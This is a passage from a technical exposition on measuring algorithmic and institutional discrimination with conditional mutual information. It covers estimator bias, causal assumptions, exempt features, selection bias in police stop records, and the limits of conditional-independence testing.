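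The estimator can also miss dependence. When a model's output is a long list of numbers, counting cases is impractical, so researchers often train a second neural network to estimate the mutual information. One such method, MINE, uses a lower bound, written here without the label for brevity:

I(output;A) ≥ E[T] − log E\*[exp(T)]

T is the score the second network gives to a pair of output and group. E is the average over real pairs, and E\* is the average after shuffling the groups among people. Training raises the right-hand side as far as it can. The best possible T makes the two sides equal, but if the network misses a pattern, the estimate is too low.

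*FairEnc* (Elhabebe, El-Baz and Liu, 2026) explains why a lower bound is a problem for fairness. It is useful for increasing mutual information, because the true value must be at least as high as the bound, but when the aim is to reduce mutual information, the bound can fall to zero while the true value stays the same. Suppose a model gives everyone in group 1 a score of 0.6, and gives half of group 2 a score of 0.3 and the other half 0.9. If the groups are the same size, the mutual information is 0.693 nats, because the score reveals everyone's group. But both groups average 0.6, so if T must be linear in the score, the bound cannot exceed zero. A threshold of 0.5 would approve all of group 1 and half of group 2.

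CLUB, a method designed for minimisation, uses an upper bound instead:

I(output;A) ≤ E[log p(a|output)] − E\*[log p(a|output)]

Here p(a|output) is the probability of a person's group given the model's output. If the right-hand side is small, the true value must be small too. In practice a second network has to estimate these probabilities, and the guarantee depends on how accurate its estimates are. In the example, a logistic regression on the score would give every person a 50% chance of belonging to each group. Both averages would be log 0.5, so the supposed upper bound would also be zero.

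Elhabebe and colleagues compared CLUB with their own estimator while training a model to detect glaucoma from eye scans and clinical notes. They wanted the image features to reveal as little as possible about patients' race, gender, ethnicity and language. Their estimator learns 64 reference vectors and gives each image a weight for each vector, based on how close the image's features are to it. It treats these weights as probabilities and computes the mutual information from their averages in each group. Because the weights come from the features, they can't reveal more about a patient than the features do. In a large enough sample, this estimator is therefore a lower bound too, and the objection to MINE applies to it.

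| Estimator | Parity gap, points | Equalized-odds gap, points | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUB | 8.2 ± 4.0 | 11.8 ± 6.5 | 0.731 ± 0.012 |
| Reference vectors | 5.1 ± 1.2 | 8.7 ± 2.4 | 0.740 ± 0.030 |

The gaps are averages over the four attributes, and the ranges are standard deviations over three training runs. Elhabebe and colleagues conclude that their estimator reduces the information that the features reveal more effectively and stably. The evidence is thin because the ranges overlap and the comparison measures gaps in diagnosis instead of the information left in the features. The comparison also leaves out MINE and all other neural lower bounds, so it does not test whether upper bounds work better in practice.

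They also varied the weight of the mutual-information penalty. The parity gap was 7.7 points at a weight of 0.1, 10.7 at 0.5, 5.1 at 1, 6.9 at 2 and 10.3 at 10. With three runs at each weight, much of the variation could be chance, but a heavier penalty did not reliably produce a smaller gap.

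## What the value says about cause

A small value indicates a weak association, but an accusation of discrimination is usually a causal claim, for example that a university rejected a woman because she was a woman and would otherwise have admitted her. Drawing a causal conclusion from the association requires assumptions that the records alone can't confirm.

### When zero means no direct effect

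In a causal diagram, an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it directly influences. For admissions, the simplest diagram has two routes from sex to the decision:

A → Y

A → X → Y

Sex has a direct effect on the decision, A → Y, if admissions officers treat men and women with identical files differently. It has a mediated effect, A → X → Y, if it influences something in the file, such as the choice of department, which then influences the decision.

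*Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* gives the standard rule, called d-separation, for reading from a diagram which variables must be independent. Holding X fixed closes the route A → X → Y, so I(Y;A|X) is zero if A has no direct effect on Y and no other open route connects them. Where two arrows meet, as in A → X ← U, the route is closed until X is held fixed, which opens it. For example, if being male and having more ability both raise a test score, a man and a woman with the same score probably differ in ability.

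Auditors need to infer the reverse, that a value of zero means there is no direct effect. This requires three assumptions. The first is that no unrecorded factor influences both the outcome and either the attribute or the covariates. The second is that separate effects do not cancel out. The third is that both groups are present at the same values of X. A university that admitted every man and no woman still had a value of zero once the auditor held the type of school fixed, because the applicants from each type were all men or all women.

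Suppose a firm hires only people who pass a test. Ability is not in the records, but it influences both the test result and the hiring decision. The test is harder on women, so 75% of the women who pass are highly able, compared with 50% of the men. The firm hires 80% of the highly able men who pass and 40% of the other men who pass. For women, the rates are 70% and 30%. Overall, the firm hires 60% of the men who pass and 60% of the women. With X as the test result, I(Y;A|X) is zero, although every woman who passes has a worse chance of being hired than a man of equal ability who passes.

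An approximate cancellation is enough to produce a small value, and it is less of a coincidence than an exact one. If the firm's penalty for women were 8 or 12 points instead of 10, the gap among people who pass would still be only 2 points. With equal numbers of men and women passing, that is about 0.0002 nats.

### Effects that pass through X

Even when all three assumptions hold, a value of zero rules out only the direct effect. *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* gives an example in which 80% of male applicants have a degree in maths and 20% in statistics, and the shares are reversed for women. On a hiring test, 51% of maths graduates and 49% of statistics graduates pass. A model that must predict either "pass" or "fail" makes the fewest errors by predicting "pass" for every maths graduate and "fail" for every statistics graduate. It therefore predicts that 80% of men and 20%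 of women will pass, although their real pass rates differ by only 1.2 percentage points. The mutual information between prediction and sex is 0.193 nats, but it is zero conditional on degree.

For police use of force, Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, split the total effect of race into a mediated and a direct part. If no hidden factor influences both stops and force, and officers use force only on people they stop, then

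total effect = (s₁ − s₀) · f₁ + (f₁ − f₀) · s₀

Here s₁ and s₀ are the shares of minority and white civilians whom officers stop, and f₁ and f₀ are the shares of those stopped who experience force. Suppose officers stop 20% of minority civilians and 10% of white civilians, and use force on 25% and 20% of those they stop. The total effect is 3 percentage points per encounter, of which 2.5 come from the difference in stops. If officers used force on 20% of those stopped in both groups, the conditional mutual information given a stop would be zero, but minority civilians would still experience force in 4% of encounters, compared with 2% for white civilians.

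### Critical and general features

Whether a mediated effect counts as unfair depends on which features it passes through. In *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions*, Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020) divide the inputs of a decision into critical features, which the decision-maker may use even if they produce a disparity, and general features, which may improve the decision only if they add no disparity. They assume someone has already chosen the critical features, for example on grounds of business necessity.

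Their starting point is counterfactual fairness. A decision is counterfactually fair if changing a person's protected attribute, with all the independent background factors U left as they were, would never change the outcome. Here U includes things like inner ability, and changing the attribute also changes every feature that the attribute influences. Dutta and colleagues define total disparity as

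I(A;(Y,U)) = I(Y;A|U)

The two sides are equal because U is independent of A. This quantity is also a conditional mutual information, but it conditions on the background factors instead of the recorded covariates. It is zero exactly when the decision is counterfactually fair. The aim is to find the non-exempt part of this total, meaning the part that the critical features don't account for.

An obvious candidate is I(Y;A|X), where X is the set of critical features. Dutta and colleagues test it and other candidates on six small examples, in which sex, ability, knowledge and skill are independent coin flips, each 0 or 1. The values in the last column follow from the definitions.

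| Case | Critical feature | General feature | Output | Non-exempt disparity? | I(Y;A\|critical), nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased coding test | ability, plus 1 for men | knowledge | sum of the two | no | 0 |
| Biased aptitude test | ability | knowledge, plus 1 for men | sum of the two | yes | 0.347 |
| Hiring on ability | ability, plus 1 for men | ability | general feature | no | 0.347 |
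| Hiring on sex | ability, plus 1 for men | ability | critical minus general | yes | 0.347 |
| Job advert, skill critical | skill | sex | sex XOR skill | yes | 0.693 |
| Job advert, nothing critical | none | sex and skill | sex XOR skill | yes | 0 |

The measure gives the desired answer for both biased tests, but the wrong one for a firm that hires on ability. The firm's coding test gives men an extra point, but the firm bases its decisions only on applicants' code samples, which reveal their true ability. Changing an applicant's sex would change the test score but not the decision, so the firm is counterfactually fair. Men with ability 0 and women with ability 1 all score 1 on the test, and together they make up half the applicants. The firm hires all of these women and none of these men, so the mutual information between sex and hiring is 0.693 nats within this group. Averaged over all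 test scores, it is 0.347 nats.

The causal diagram is A → X ← U → Y, and holding the test score fixed creates an association between sex and ability. I(Y;A|X) is the same for this firm as for one that subtracts one score from the other to recover the applicant's sex and then hires only men, although the parity gap is 0 points for the first firm and 100 for the second. The fair firm could lower its I(Y;A|X) to zero by hiring on the biased test instead of ability.

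The example of the firm that hires on sex also shows a weakness of judging fairness by causal routes. The only route from sex to the decision passes through the coding test, a critical feature, so a rule that exempts every route through a critical feature would exempt this firm. Dutta and colleagues object that the coding test alone reveals much less about sex than the two scores together, so the general feature is partly responsible.

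### The job advert

XOR, short for "exclusive or", is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Let A be 1 for women and 0 for men, let skill be 1 for people above some threshold and 0 for everyone else, and let the firm show a software job advert when A XOR skill is 1. Only skilled men and unskilled women then see the advert.

With 100 people in each of the four combinations, 100 of the 200 men and 100 of the 200 women see the advert. The parity gap is zero and so is I(Y;A). Holding skill fixed changes this completely. Among skilled people, every man and no woman sees the advert, and among unskilled people it is the other way round. Anyone who knows a person's skill and whether they saw the advert can work out their sex, so

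I(Y;A|skill) = H(A|skill) − H(A|skill,Y) = 0.693 − 0 nats

That is one bit, the maximum for two groups. Dutta and colleagues call this masked disparity because skill hides the influence of sex in the overall rates.

Adding another covariate can take the value back to zero. If the auditor also holds school type fixed, and school type perfectly predicts sex, each group contains only one sex and there is no one to compare. For the same adverts and the same people, the value is therefore 0 with no covariates, 0.693 with one and 0 with two.

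If the records omit skill, or the auditor leaves it out because it isn't critical to the job, the masked disparity stays hidden. Whether that is a failure depends on the second input. *An Information-Theoretic Quantification of Discrimination with Exempt Features* (2020), an earlier and shorter paper by the same researchers, describes adverts for expensive housing that go to white people with high incomes and black people with low incomes. If a coin toss replaced income, the same formula would randomise who sees the advert, which could be a way of preventing discrimination. The earlier measure therefore ignored masking by general features, but the later one counts it because a general feature may be something like skill.

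### Unique and synergistic information

Partial information decomposition, a branch of information theory, explains why conditioning can move the value in either direction. It divides what the outcome and the covariates together reveal about the attribute into four parts, none of which can be negative. Unique information is available from only one of the two sources, so each source has its own. Redundant information is available from either. Synergistic information is available only from the two combined. Writing Uni for the outcome's unique information, Red for redundant and Syn for synergistic,

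I(Y;A) = Uni + Red

I(Y;A|X) = Uni + Syn

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

I(Y;A|X) − I(Y;A) = Syn − Red

Conditioning on covariates removes the information about the group that they share with the outcome (redundant information) and adds the information that they and the outcome give only in combination (synergistic information). Of the two universities with chemistry and English departments, the one that admitted men and women at equal rates within each department had only redundant information, so conditioning lowered the value. The one whose departments favoured opposite sexes had only synergistic information, so conditioning raised it. Covariates can matter even when the value doesn't change, because the redundant and synergistic parts may be equal.

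These equations don't determine the four parts until one of them has a definition. Dutta and colleagues use

Uni = min over Q of I_Q(Y;A|X)

where Q ranges over all joint distributions that preserve two relationships, the one between attribute and outcome and the one between attribute and covariates. The relationship between outcome and covariates may change. For the job advert, sex is independent of who sees the advert and also of skill. One permitted Q makes all three independent, which gives a conditional value of zero. The unique information is therefore zero, and the whole 0.693 nats is synergistic.

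Unique information is also zero for the firm that hires on ability, where the full measure gave a false alarm. Among the six examples, it is positive only for the biased aptitude test (0.216 nats) and for hiring on sex (0.347 nats). It never indicates disparity when a decision is counterfactually fair, but it misses both versions of the job advert. Synergy can come from masked discrimination or from a fair decision that corrects a biased score, so a measure that excludes synergy avoids the false alarms but also misses the masked discrimination.

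### What no observational measure can do

Anyone can compute an observational measure from the joint distribution of the recorded variables, without knowing what causes what. Dutta and colleagues list six properties that a measure of non-exempt disparity should have, and compare three observational measures against them. The third measure holds the critical features fixed, along with some general features that the auditor suspects of masking disparity.

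| Desired property | Unique information | I(Y;A\|critical) | I(Y;A\|critical and some general) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero if the attribute has no causal influence on the output | Yes | Not always | Not always |
| Positive if the output has unique information about the attribute | Yes | Yes | Not always |
| Detects non-exempt masked disparity | No | Only if critical features do the masking | Only if the features held fixed do the masking |
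| Equals total disparity if no feature is critical | No | No | No |
| Never rises when more features become critical | Yes | No | No |
| Zero if every feature is critical | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The value in the last row is zero by construction, as it is for every model when X contains all the model's inputs. A zero is desirable here because declaring every input critical exempts all disparity.

Dutta and colleagues prove that no observational measure can have all six properties. Their proof uses two firms with the same rule, which outputs the XOR of an applicant's coding-test result and sex. At one firm, a fault in the test reverses women's results, so the recorded result is sex XOR skill. The rule undoes the reversal and outputs skill. Sex has no influence on the output, so the measure should be zero. At the other firm, the test works correctly and the same rule produces the discriminatory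 job advert, so the measure should be positive.

The two firms' records are indistinguishable. In both, sex and test result look like independent coin flips, and the output is their XOR. Any statistic computed from the records must therefore be the same for both firms. If the auditor holds the test result fixed, I(Y;A|X) is 0.693 nats at both. If the auditor holds nothing fixed, I(Y;A) is zero at both, so a zero is no easier to interpret than a positive value.

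The theorem needs only one such pair, so it holds even though a test that reverses one sex's results is far-fetched. An auditor who knows from outside evidence that the test is reliable can rule out the first firm, and the conditional value then has a clear meaning. Dutta and colleagues propose a measure that has all six properties, but computing it requires the complete causal model, including the hidden factors. They acknowledge that the properties don't determine how large the measure should be when it isn't zero.

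They also trained neural networks on simulated data with known causes, using approximate versions of the observational measures as penalties. When a critical feature masked the disparity, the penalty on I(Y;A|critical) reduced it, while penalties on unique information and on I(Y;A) had little effect. When the labels were unbiased, the same penalty responded to a disparity that didn't exist. It made the model significantly less accurate and slightly increased its true non-exempt disparity, so lowering I(Y;A|critical) in training can make a model less fair.

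### When discrimination decides who is in the records

Police records, like those from New York, usually include only people whom officers stopped, and personnel files include only people whom a firm hired. Using such records means holding the earlier decision fixed. In an invented example, officers encounter 200 white and 200 black civilians. Half of each group show seriously suspicious behaviour, and the rest show only minor signs.

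| Behaviour | Group | Encountered | Stopped | Force used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | White | 100 | 100 | 30 |
| Serious | Black | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Minor | White | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Minor | Black | 100 | 100 | 20 |

The records don't describe behaviour, and they show force in 30 of 100 stops of white people and 60 of 200 stops of black people. Both rates are 30%, so the value is zero. But officers stopped black people for behaviour they ignored in white people, and they used force more often on black people than on white people whose behaviour was equally serious. The stops for minor behaviour were less likely to lead to force, so they lowered the rate for black people and hid this difference. If the 100 white people whom officers did not stop are included, the rates are 15% for white people and 30% for black people, and the value is 0.016 nats.

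Recording behaviour would only partly help. The value among stops would be 0.004 nats, all of it from the serious cases, because the minor cases include no white people to compare with.

*Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) reanalysed New York stops from 2003 to 2013 to estimate how much bias in who is stopped distorts the results. An analysis that ignores this bias implies that officers handcuffed about 10,000 black and Hispanic people because of their race, but the corrected estimate is about 56,000. The correction also raises the estimated share of uses of force against black and Hispanic people that were discriminatory from 10% to 39%.

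The correction depends on an estimate, taken from other research, of the share of stops of minority civilians that would not have happened if the civilian had been white. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, in *Corrigendum*, give the article's stated values as 0.32 for black civilians and 0.35 for Hispanic civilians. The correction also assumes that officers never stop someone only because the person is white. The records then lack one kind of case, white civilians whom officers let pass but would have stopped if they had been minorities.

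Zhao and colleagues avoid estimating how many stops were discriminatory by comparing the risk of force per encounter instead of per stop:

risk ratio per encounter = risk ratio per stop × (odds that a stop involves a black person / odds that an encounter does)

If 80% of stops and 25% of encounters involve black people, the odds that the person is black are 4 among stops and 1/3 among encounters, so the second factor is 4 divided by 1/3, or 12. In the New York data, black people had 1.29 times the risk of white people per stop. The estimated ratio per encounter was 13.6 using a population survey of the metropolitan area for the racial make-up of encounters, and 32.3 using a national survey about contact with the police.

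The large corrected ratios come mostly from the second factor, which is also the least certain part. Neither survey records encounters, and police may patrol areas with more black residents. Zhao and colleagues call the surveys crude approximations and acknowledge that missing information about behaviour may have inflated the results, though they think it highly implausible that this explains such large ratios. They also prove that even when race affects stops and force in the same direction, its average effect among people who were stopped can have the opposite sign.

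Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, reply that selection need not invalidate studies of later decisions. In their example, a prosecutor reads an arrested person's file and decides whether to charge. The arrests may be discriminatory, but if the researcher has everything the prosecutor saw, comparing black and white people with identical files still shows whether race influenced the charging decision. The comparison is valid if there is overlap and if subset ignorability holds, meaning that among arrested people with the same X, race as the prosecutor perceives it is independent of how the prosecutor would decide under either perception.

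*Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, the rejoinder by Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, examines the same condition for police records. An earlier version includes a proof that the condition can hold only if selection bias and omitted-variable bias exactly cancel, which would be an odd coincidence to rely on.

The two sides disagree less about prosecutors with complete files than about police. A prosecutor who knows a suspect only from the file can't react to behaviour the file omits, but an officer who stops someone and then uses force may react to the same unrecorded behaviour in both decisions. Gaebler and colleagues themselves say that discrimination is hard to measure when one person makes both decisions, and give use of force as their example. A value of zero is therefore better evidence about a later decision-maker who works from a complete record than about a police officer.

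Correcting for selection doesn't establish cause either. In *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions*, Leavitt, Bowers and Miratrix (2026) reanalysed the 2003–2013 New York stops and considered a second assumption, that within the same patrol context, every encounter is equally likely to be with a minority civilian. That assumption fails if officers who use force more readily also choose blocks with more minority residents. Minority civilians would then experience more force even if each officer treated everyone alike.

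Leavitt and colleagues first assume a level of discrimination in stops and correct for it. They then let the odds that an encounter is with a minority civilian differ between encounters in the same context by up to a factor Γ. At plausible levels of discrimination in stops, they find a substantial racial disparity in force, so the small gap in the raw records is poor evidence of equal treatment. The larger corrected gap still doesn't prove that officers discriminated in using force, because a Γ only slightly above 1 is enough to undermine that conclusion. Census data show that most patrol areas are mixed enough to allow such differences in odds, but not that the differences occur.

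### Can race or sex be a cause?

All these claims about cause require imagining a person with a different race or sex. The statistician Paul Holland objected that something no one can change can't have a well-defined effect, a position known by the slogan "no causation without manipulation". The objection applies especially to counterfactual fairness, which requires saying what an applicant's test score would have been if the applicant were of the other sex.

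One reply is to change the race that the decision-maker perceives. Researchers have sent employers identical applications under different names, and Gaebler and colleagues imagine replacing "white" with "Black" in an incident report before the prosecutor reads it. This gives a clear experiment and is close to the legal idea of disparate treatment. But it covers only discrimination from the moment of perception on, and leaves out any earlier effect of race on the person's criminal record or the officer's account.

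Knox and colleagues instead compare an encounter with a hypothetical one that involves a different civilian at the same place and time, with the same criminal activity. Race then includes everything that comes with it, such as skin tone, dialect and clothing. Leavitt and colleagues likewise define race as the status a civilian already has when they cross paths with an officer, rather than as the officer's perception, and treat the race the officer records on the form as a proxy for that status.

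The definition of race affects which covariates an auditor can hold fixed. If race means a word in a report, dialect is a separate fact about the person and may belong in X. But if race includes dialect, putting dialect in X holds part of the cause fixed and can push the value towards zero. The starting point matters in the same way. An effect that counts as direct if the process starts at arrest is only part of a longer chain if it starts on the street. Gaebler and colleagues note that there is no clear moment at which race is "assigned", since even the population that officers encounter may reflect earlier decisions about where to patrol.

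## Estimating the value and testing whether it is zero

In the examples so far, the counts describe the whole population. An auditor usually has only a sample and must estimate the value from it. The estimation error can easily be larger than the values discussed here. Estimates from counts are usually too high, while those from nearest-neighbour methods with many covariates are too low.

### Counting in cells

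The simplest method, the plug-in estimate, puts the sample proportions into the formula for I(Y;A|X). When Y and A are independent given X, this estimate is too high on average. Chance alone gives men and women slightly different admission rates in each stratum, and because the measure is never negative, these differences add up across strata instead of cancelling.

Take a stratum of m applicants with two groups and a yes-or-no decision. At independence, 2m times the stratum's estimate roughly follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, whose mean is 1, so the estimate averages 1/(2m). Its weight in the overall value is m/n, where n is the total number of applicants. Each stratum therefore adds 1/(2n), whatever its size, and K strata add

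K / (2n)

With 500 strata and 10,000 applicants, sampling noise alone produces an estimate of about 0.025 nats even when the true value is zero. If the groups were balanced and the university admitted half the applicants, a reader would mistake that for a typical gap of 22 percentage points in admission rates. The auditor would need 200,000 applicants to reduce the noise to 0.00125 nats, the value that corresponds to a 5-point gap.

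The noise grows with more groups or outcomes. Xu's general formula multiplies K/(2n) by the number of outcomes minus one and by the number of groups minus one. The task with 20 occupations and nine racial groups has about 2,500 people, so the formula gives 0.6 nats, over 100 times the loosest of the three thresholds used there. The formula is crude when there are more combinations than people, and Xu's estimates are less noisy because they average predicted probabilities instead of counting decisions. But an auditor who counted decisions could not use that sample to tell whether the true value was below any of those thresholds.

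The upward error makes a model look less fair than it is, so Xu describes it as conservative, but this holds only while each stratum contains many people. The table shows the average estimate when half the applicants are women, the university admits half of all applicants at random, and every stratum has the same number of people.

| People in each stratum | Formula, nats | Actual average, nats |
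|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 20 | 0.025 | 0.028 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.164 |
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.185 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.173 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 |

The university treats everyone alike, but as the auditor divides applicants into finer strata, the estimate rises to 0.185 nats and then falls to zero. Once each stratum contains only one person, the estimate would be zero even if the university rejected every woman, because there is nobody in the same stratum to compare her with.

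One remedy is to subtract the expected noise from the estimate. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) applies such corrections to motor insurance and shows that the corrected statistic averages zero when the variables are independent. Its simulated statistics for 500 observations also match the chi-square distribution. That match can't validate the correction for dependent variables, because the chi-square result doesn't apply to them.

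When there are many fairly small strata, a chi-square test can reject far too often even if outcome and protected attribute are independent within each stratum. With 500 strata of 20 people, the test at the 5% level rejects when the estimate exceeds 0.0277 nats. In the balanced example, the average estimate under independence is also 0.0277, so the test would wrongly report unequal treatment about half the time. A permutation test avoids this problem. The auditor shuffles the labels "man" and "woman" within each stratum, recalculates the estimate, and repeats this about 1,000 times. The shuffled data have the same strata but no real dependence, so their estimates show how large the noise is.

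A fixed cutoff can't replace this comparison. *Testing Conditional Independence on Discrete Data using Stochastic Complexity* (2019) points out that the right cutoff depends on the sample size and the complexity of the distribution.

### Nearest neighbours

An auditor who estimates the value by counting must sort continuous covariates, such as test scores, into bands. *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (Mesner and Shalizi, 2019) describes a method that instead compares each person with the most similar people.

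For each applicant, the method finds the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, taking outcome, group and covariates together. The distance between two people is their largest difference on any single variable, and two different categories count as a distance of 1. The method then counts the other people within that distance four times: on all the variables (k̃), on outcome and covariates (n_YX), on group and covariates (n_AX), and on covariates alone (n_X). The applicant's contribution is

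log k̃ − log n_YX − log n_AX + log n_X

Suppose 100 applicants have files similar to that of an admitted man. Of these, 50 are men, 50 were admitted, and 25 are admitted men. His contribution is log[(25 × 100)/(50 × 50)], which is zero. The estimate is the average contribution, or zero if that average is negative. For continuous data, the digamma function replaces the logarithm, and the two are close for large counts.

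Mesner and Shalizi prove that the estimate approaches the true value as the sample grows, if the number of covariates stays fixed and k grows more slowly than the sample. They also prove that the estimate approaches zero if the sample stays fixed and the number of covariates grows. The added covariates need not be related to sex or admission, as long as they keep adding new information of some kind.

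With categorical outcomes and groups, the estimate can be exactly zero. Suppose X contains 25 independent covariates, each with a standard deviation of 1. Only about 7 in 100,000 people are within a distance of 1 of a person who is average on everything, and even fewer are that close to anyone else. In a sample of 5,000, the seventh-nearest neighbour is therefore almost always more than 1 away. At that distance a difference in sex or decision does not matter, so all four counts are the same and every contribution is zero. The estimate would be zero whether a university rejected every woman or admitted people by lottery.

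Mesner and Shalizi acknowledge this bias, but they write that estimates near zero indicate likely independence. That reading is safe only when there are few covariates relative to the sample size. They add that the sampling distribution of their estimate is unknown, so it has no ready-made confidence interval. They mention the bootstrap as one possibility, but neighbouring people's contributions to the estimate are not independent of each other.

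### Fitting the probabilities with a classifier

The 2026 version of *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* trains a classifier on part of the data to estimate the probability, at each x, that a person is an admitted man, a rejected man, an admitted woman or a rejected woman. Adding these probabilities in pairs gives the chance of admission and the chance of being a woman at each x. Separate models for the combinations, admission and sex might give probabilities that do not agree with each other.

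The auditor could now put the fitted probabilities into the formula for each person in the rest of the data, the evaluation sample, and average the results. Any dependence the classifier has picked up by chance would then count as real. Suppose the four combinations each have a true probability of 25%, but the classifier gives 30% each to admitted men and rejected women and 20% each to rejected men and admitted women. The formula gives 0.020 nats, although the true value is zero.

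The one-step estimator tries to correct this error with the evaluation sample. It averages the logarithm of the fitted ratio over the combinations that actually occurred:

(1/n) Σ log [ p̂(yᵢ,aᵢ|xᵢ) / ( p̂(yᵢ|xᵢ) p̂(aᵢ|xᵢ) ) ]

The ratio is 0.30/0.25, or 1.2, for the two combinations that the classifier overrates, and 0.8 for the other two. Each pair makes up half of the evaluation sample, so the average log ratio is (log 1.2 + log 0.8)/2, or −0.020 nats. The corrected estimate is too low by as much as the uncorrected estimate was too high.

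The correction overshoots because it treats a curved relationship as a straight line. When the fitted chances of admission and of being a woman are right and the two are independent, the one-step estimate has an average equal to the negative of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and fitted joint probabilities. Any error in the joint fit therefore pushes the average below zero, although the true measure can't be negative.

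The targeted estimator, TMLE (targeted maximum likelihood estimation), changes the fitted probabilities before using them. Let L be the logarithm of the fitted ratio for a combination, and let h(x) be the average of L under the fitted probabilities at x. The auditor multiplies each fitted probability by

exp( ε · (L − h(x)) )

and rescales the four results so that they add up to 1. The auditor chooses ε to make the evaluation data more likely, then recalculates L and h and repeats the step until the average L of the people in the sample equals the average h. That average is the estimate. It can't be negative, because each h(x) is a Kullback-Leibler divergence.

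A negative ε weakens the fitted dependence, and ε = −1 removes it. In the example, the four combinations are equally common in the evaluation sample, so the update sets ε to −1, which makes every probability 25% and the estimate zero.

The update can only strengthen or weaken a pattern already present in the classifier's fitted probabilities. Where those probabilities show no dependence, L is zero for all four combinations and the multiplication changes nothing. If the classifier is too simple, or its training stops too early, to capture how a university treats women in one department, the targeted estimate won't capture it either.

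### Simulations at true independence

*Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* tested both estimators on simulated data in which the true value is zero. It used half of each dataset for training and half for evaluation. Its test rejects independence if the estimate minus 1.645 standard errors is above zero, which should happen 5% of the time.

| Simulation | Estimator | Average error, nats | 95% intervals containing zero | Tests rejecting |
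|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 covariates, 5,000 people | One-step | −0.0186 | 3% | 0% |
| 30 covariates, 5,000 people | Targeted | 0.0006 | 97% | 9% |
| 3 covariates, 10,000 people | One-step | −0.0097 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 covariates, 10,000 people | Targeted | 0.0001 | 100% | 0% |

The one-step test never gives a false positive, but only because its estimates are far too low, so it would probably miss real dependence too. The weakest dependence in the three-covariate experiment has a true value of 0.0054 nats, equivalent to a gap of about 10 percentage points between balanced groups. If the average error at that value were still −0.0097, the estimate would usually be negative.

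The targeted estimator is much better. Its error of 0.0006 nats corresponds to a gap of 3 or 4 points, which is small enough for many audits but not for one meant to detect a gap of that size. Its rejection rates of 9% and 0% are on either side of the intended 5%, so the test's error rate isn't under control.

The simulation with 30 covariates also shows how the choice of X affects the estimate. Five covariates are shared causes of group membership and outcome, eight influence only the outcome, and 17 are noise. Group and outcome have no connection apart from the shared causes. The researchers always included the other 25 covariates in X and added the shared causes one at a time, simulating 200 datasets at each stage. The true value is above zero until all five shared causes are in X, and the estimates and rejection rates changed with each set of covariates.

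X predicts the outcome fairly well from the beginning because it contains the eight covariates that influence only the outcome. But the researchers emphasise that these covariates do nothing to remove the association between group and outcome. An auditor therefore can't justify a set of covariates by showing that it predicts decisions accurately.

They compared their estimator with the nearest-neighbour method only in the experiment with three covariates. With 25 or more independent covariates, the nearest-neighbour estimate would be zero at every stage, even those with real dependence.

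### Why ordinary intervals fail at zero

Ordinary confidence intervals rely on the influence function, which describes how the value changes if one gives slightly more weight to one kind of person. For conditional mutual information it is

φ(y,a,x) = log [ p(y,a|x) / ( p(y|x) p(a|x) ) ] − I(Y;A|X)

The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the standard deviation of φ divided by √n. At independence, the ratio is 1 for everyone and the value is zero, so φ is zero for everyone. Its standard deviation is therefore zero, and the theoretical interval has no width.

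Estimates still vary when the gap is zero. Because the value grows with the square of the gap, small errors in the probabilities then have no first-order effect, only second-order effects, which are smaller and do not follow a normal distribution. The intervals in the simulations had some width because the fitted ratios were not exactly 1, but this width is not guaranteed to match the real error, so coverage could be good in one simulation and poor in another.

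The same thing happens without covariates. *On the use of Mutual Information for Testing Independence* (2025) finds that the gradient of mutual information vanishes at independence, so it uses a second-order approximation. *Estimating the Directed Information and Testing for Causality* (2015) considers successive states of a Markov chain, a process in which each state depends only on the one before. It proves that the estimation error is approximately normal and shrinks like 1/√n if the states are dependent, whereas the estimate follows a chi-square distribution and shrinks like 1/n if they are independent.

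The same problem affects small positive values. For balanced groups with a 5-point gap, φ has a standard deviation of 0.05, so the standard error with 10,000 people is 0.0005 nats. Estimating from counts in 500 strata adds about 0.025 nats of second-order noise, which is 50 times the standard error and is not included in an interval based on φ.

### Shah and Peters' theorem

If X takes only a few values, the auditor can test independence separately at each value and combine the results. This does not work in general when X is continuous, because no two people have exactly the same covariates. Shah and Peters (2019), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove a stronger result that applies to any test. Suppose a test wrongly rejects at most 5% of the time in every case where Y and A are independent given a continuous X. Then it also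 rejects at most 5% of the time in every case where they are dependent given X, so it detects dependence no better than rejecting at random 5% of the time.

The proof works by encoding the protected attribute in the covariates. Suppose a university favours men among applicants with equal test scores, and we change the thirtieth decimal place of each score so that it is even for women and odd for men. The new scores determine sex, so I(Y;A|X) is zero, as it was for the perfect proxy of school type. A valid test at the 5% level can therefore reject the hypothesis of zero at most 5% of the time on the altered data. The change is too small to affect the test's result, so the same limit applies to the original data.

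A test could be designed to detect an attribute hidden in the thirtieth decimal place of X. Shah and Peters therefore consider many ways to hide the attribute and show that the test must miss at least one. Their theorem covers yes-or-no outcomes and two-group attributes, as long as X is continuous.

Grouping scores into bands avoids the theorem, but the test then checks independence given the band rather than the exact score. If men have higher scores than women within a band and the university admits by score, men in that band will have a higher admission rate. The test may then correctly reject independence given the band, even though the university treats men and women with the same score alike.

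Testing is also possible if the auditor knows the distribution of A given X. Researchers know it in experiments where they randomly assign names to identical job applications, because they set the probabilities themselves. Auditors rarely know it for records of real decisions, so most tests rely on the assumption that regression can estimate the necessary relationships from the data.

### Testing with residuals

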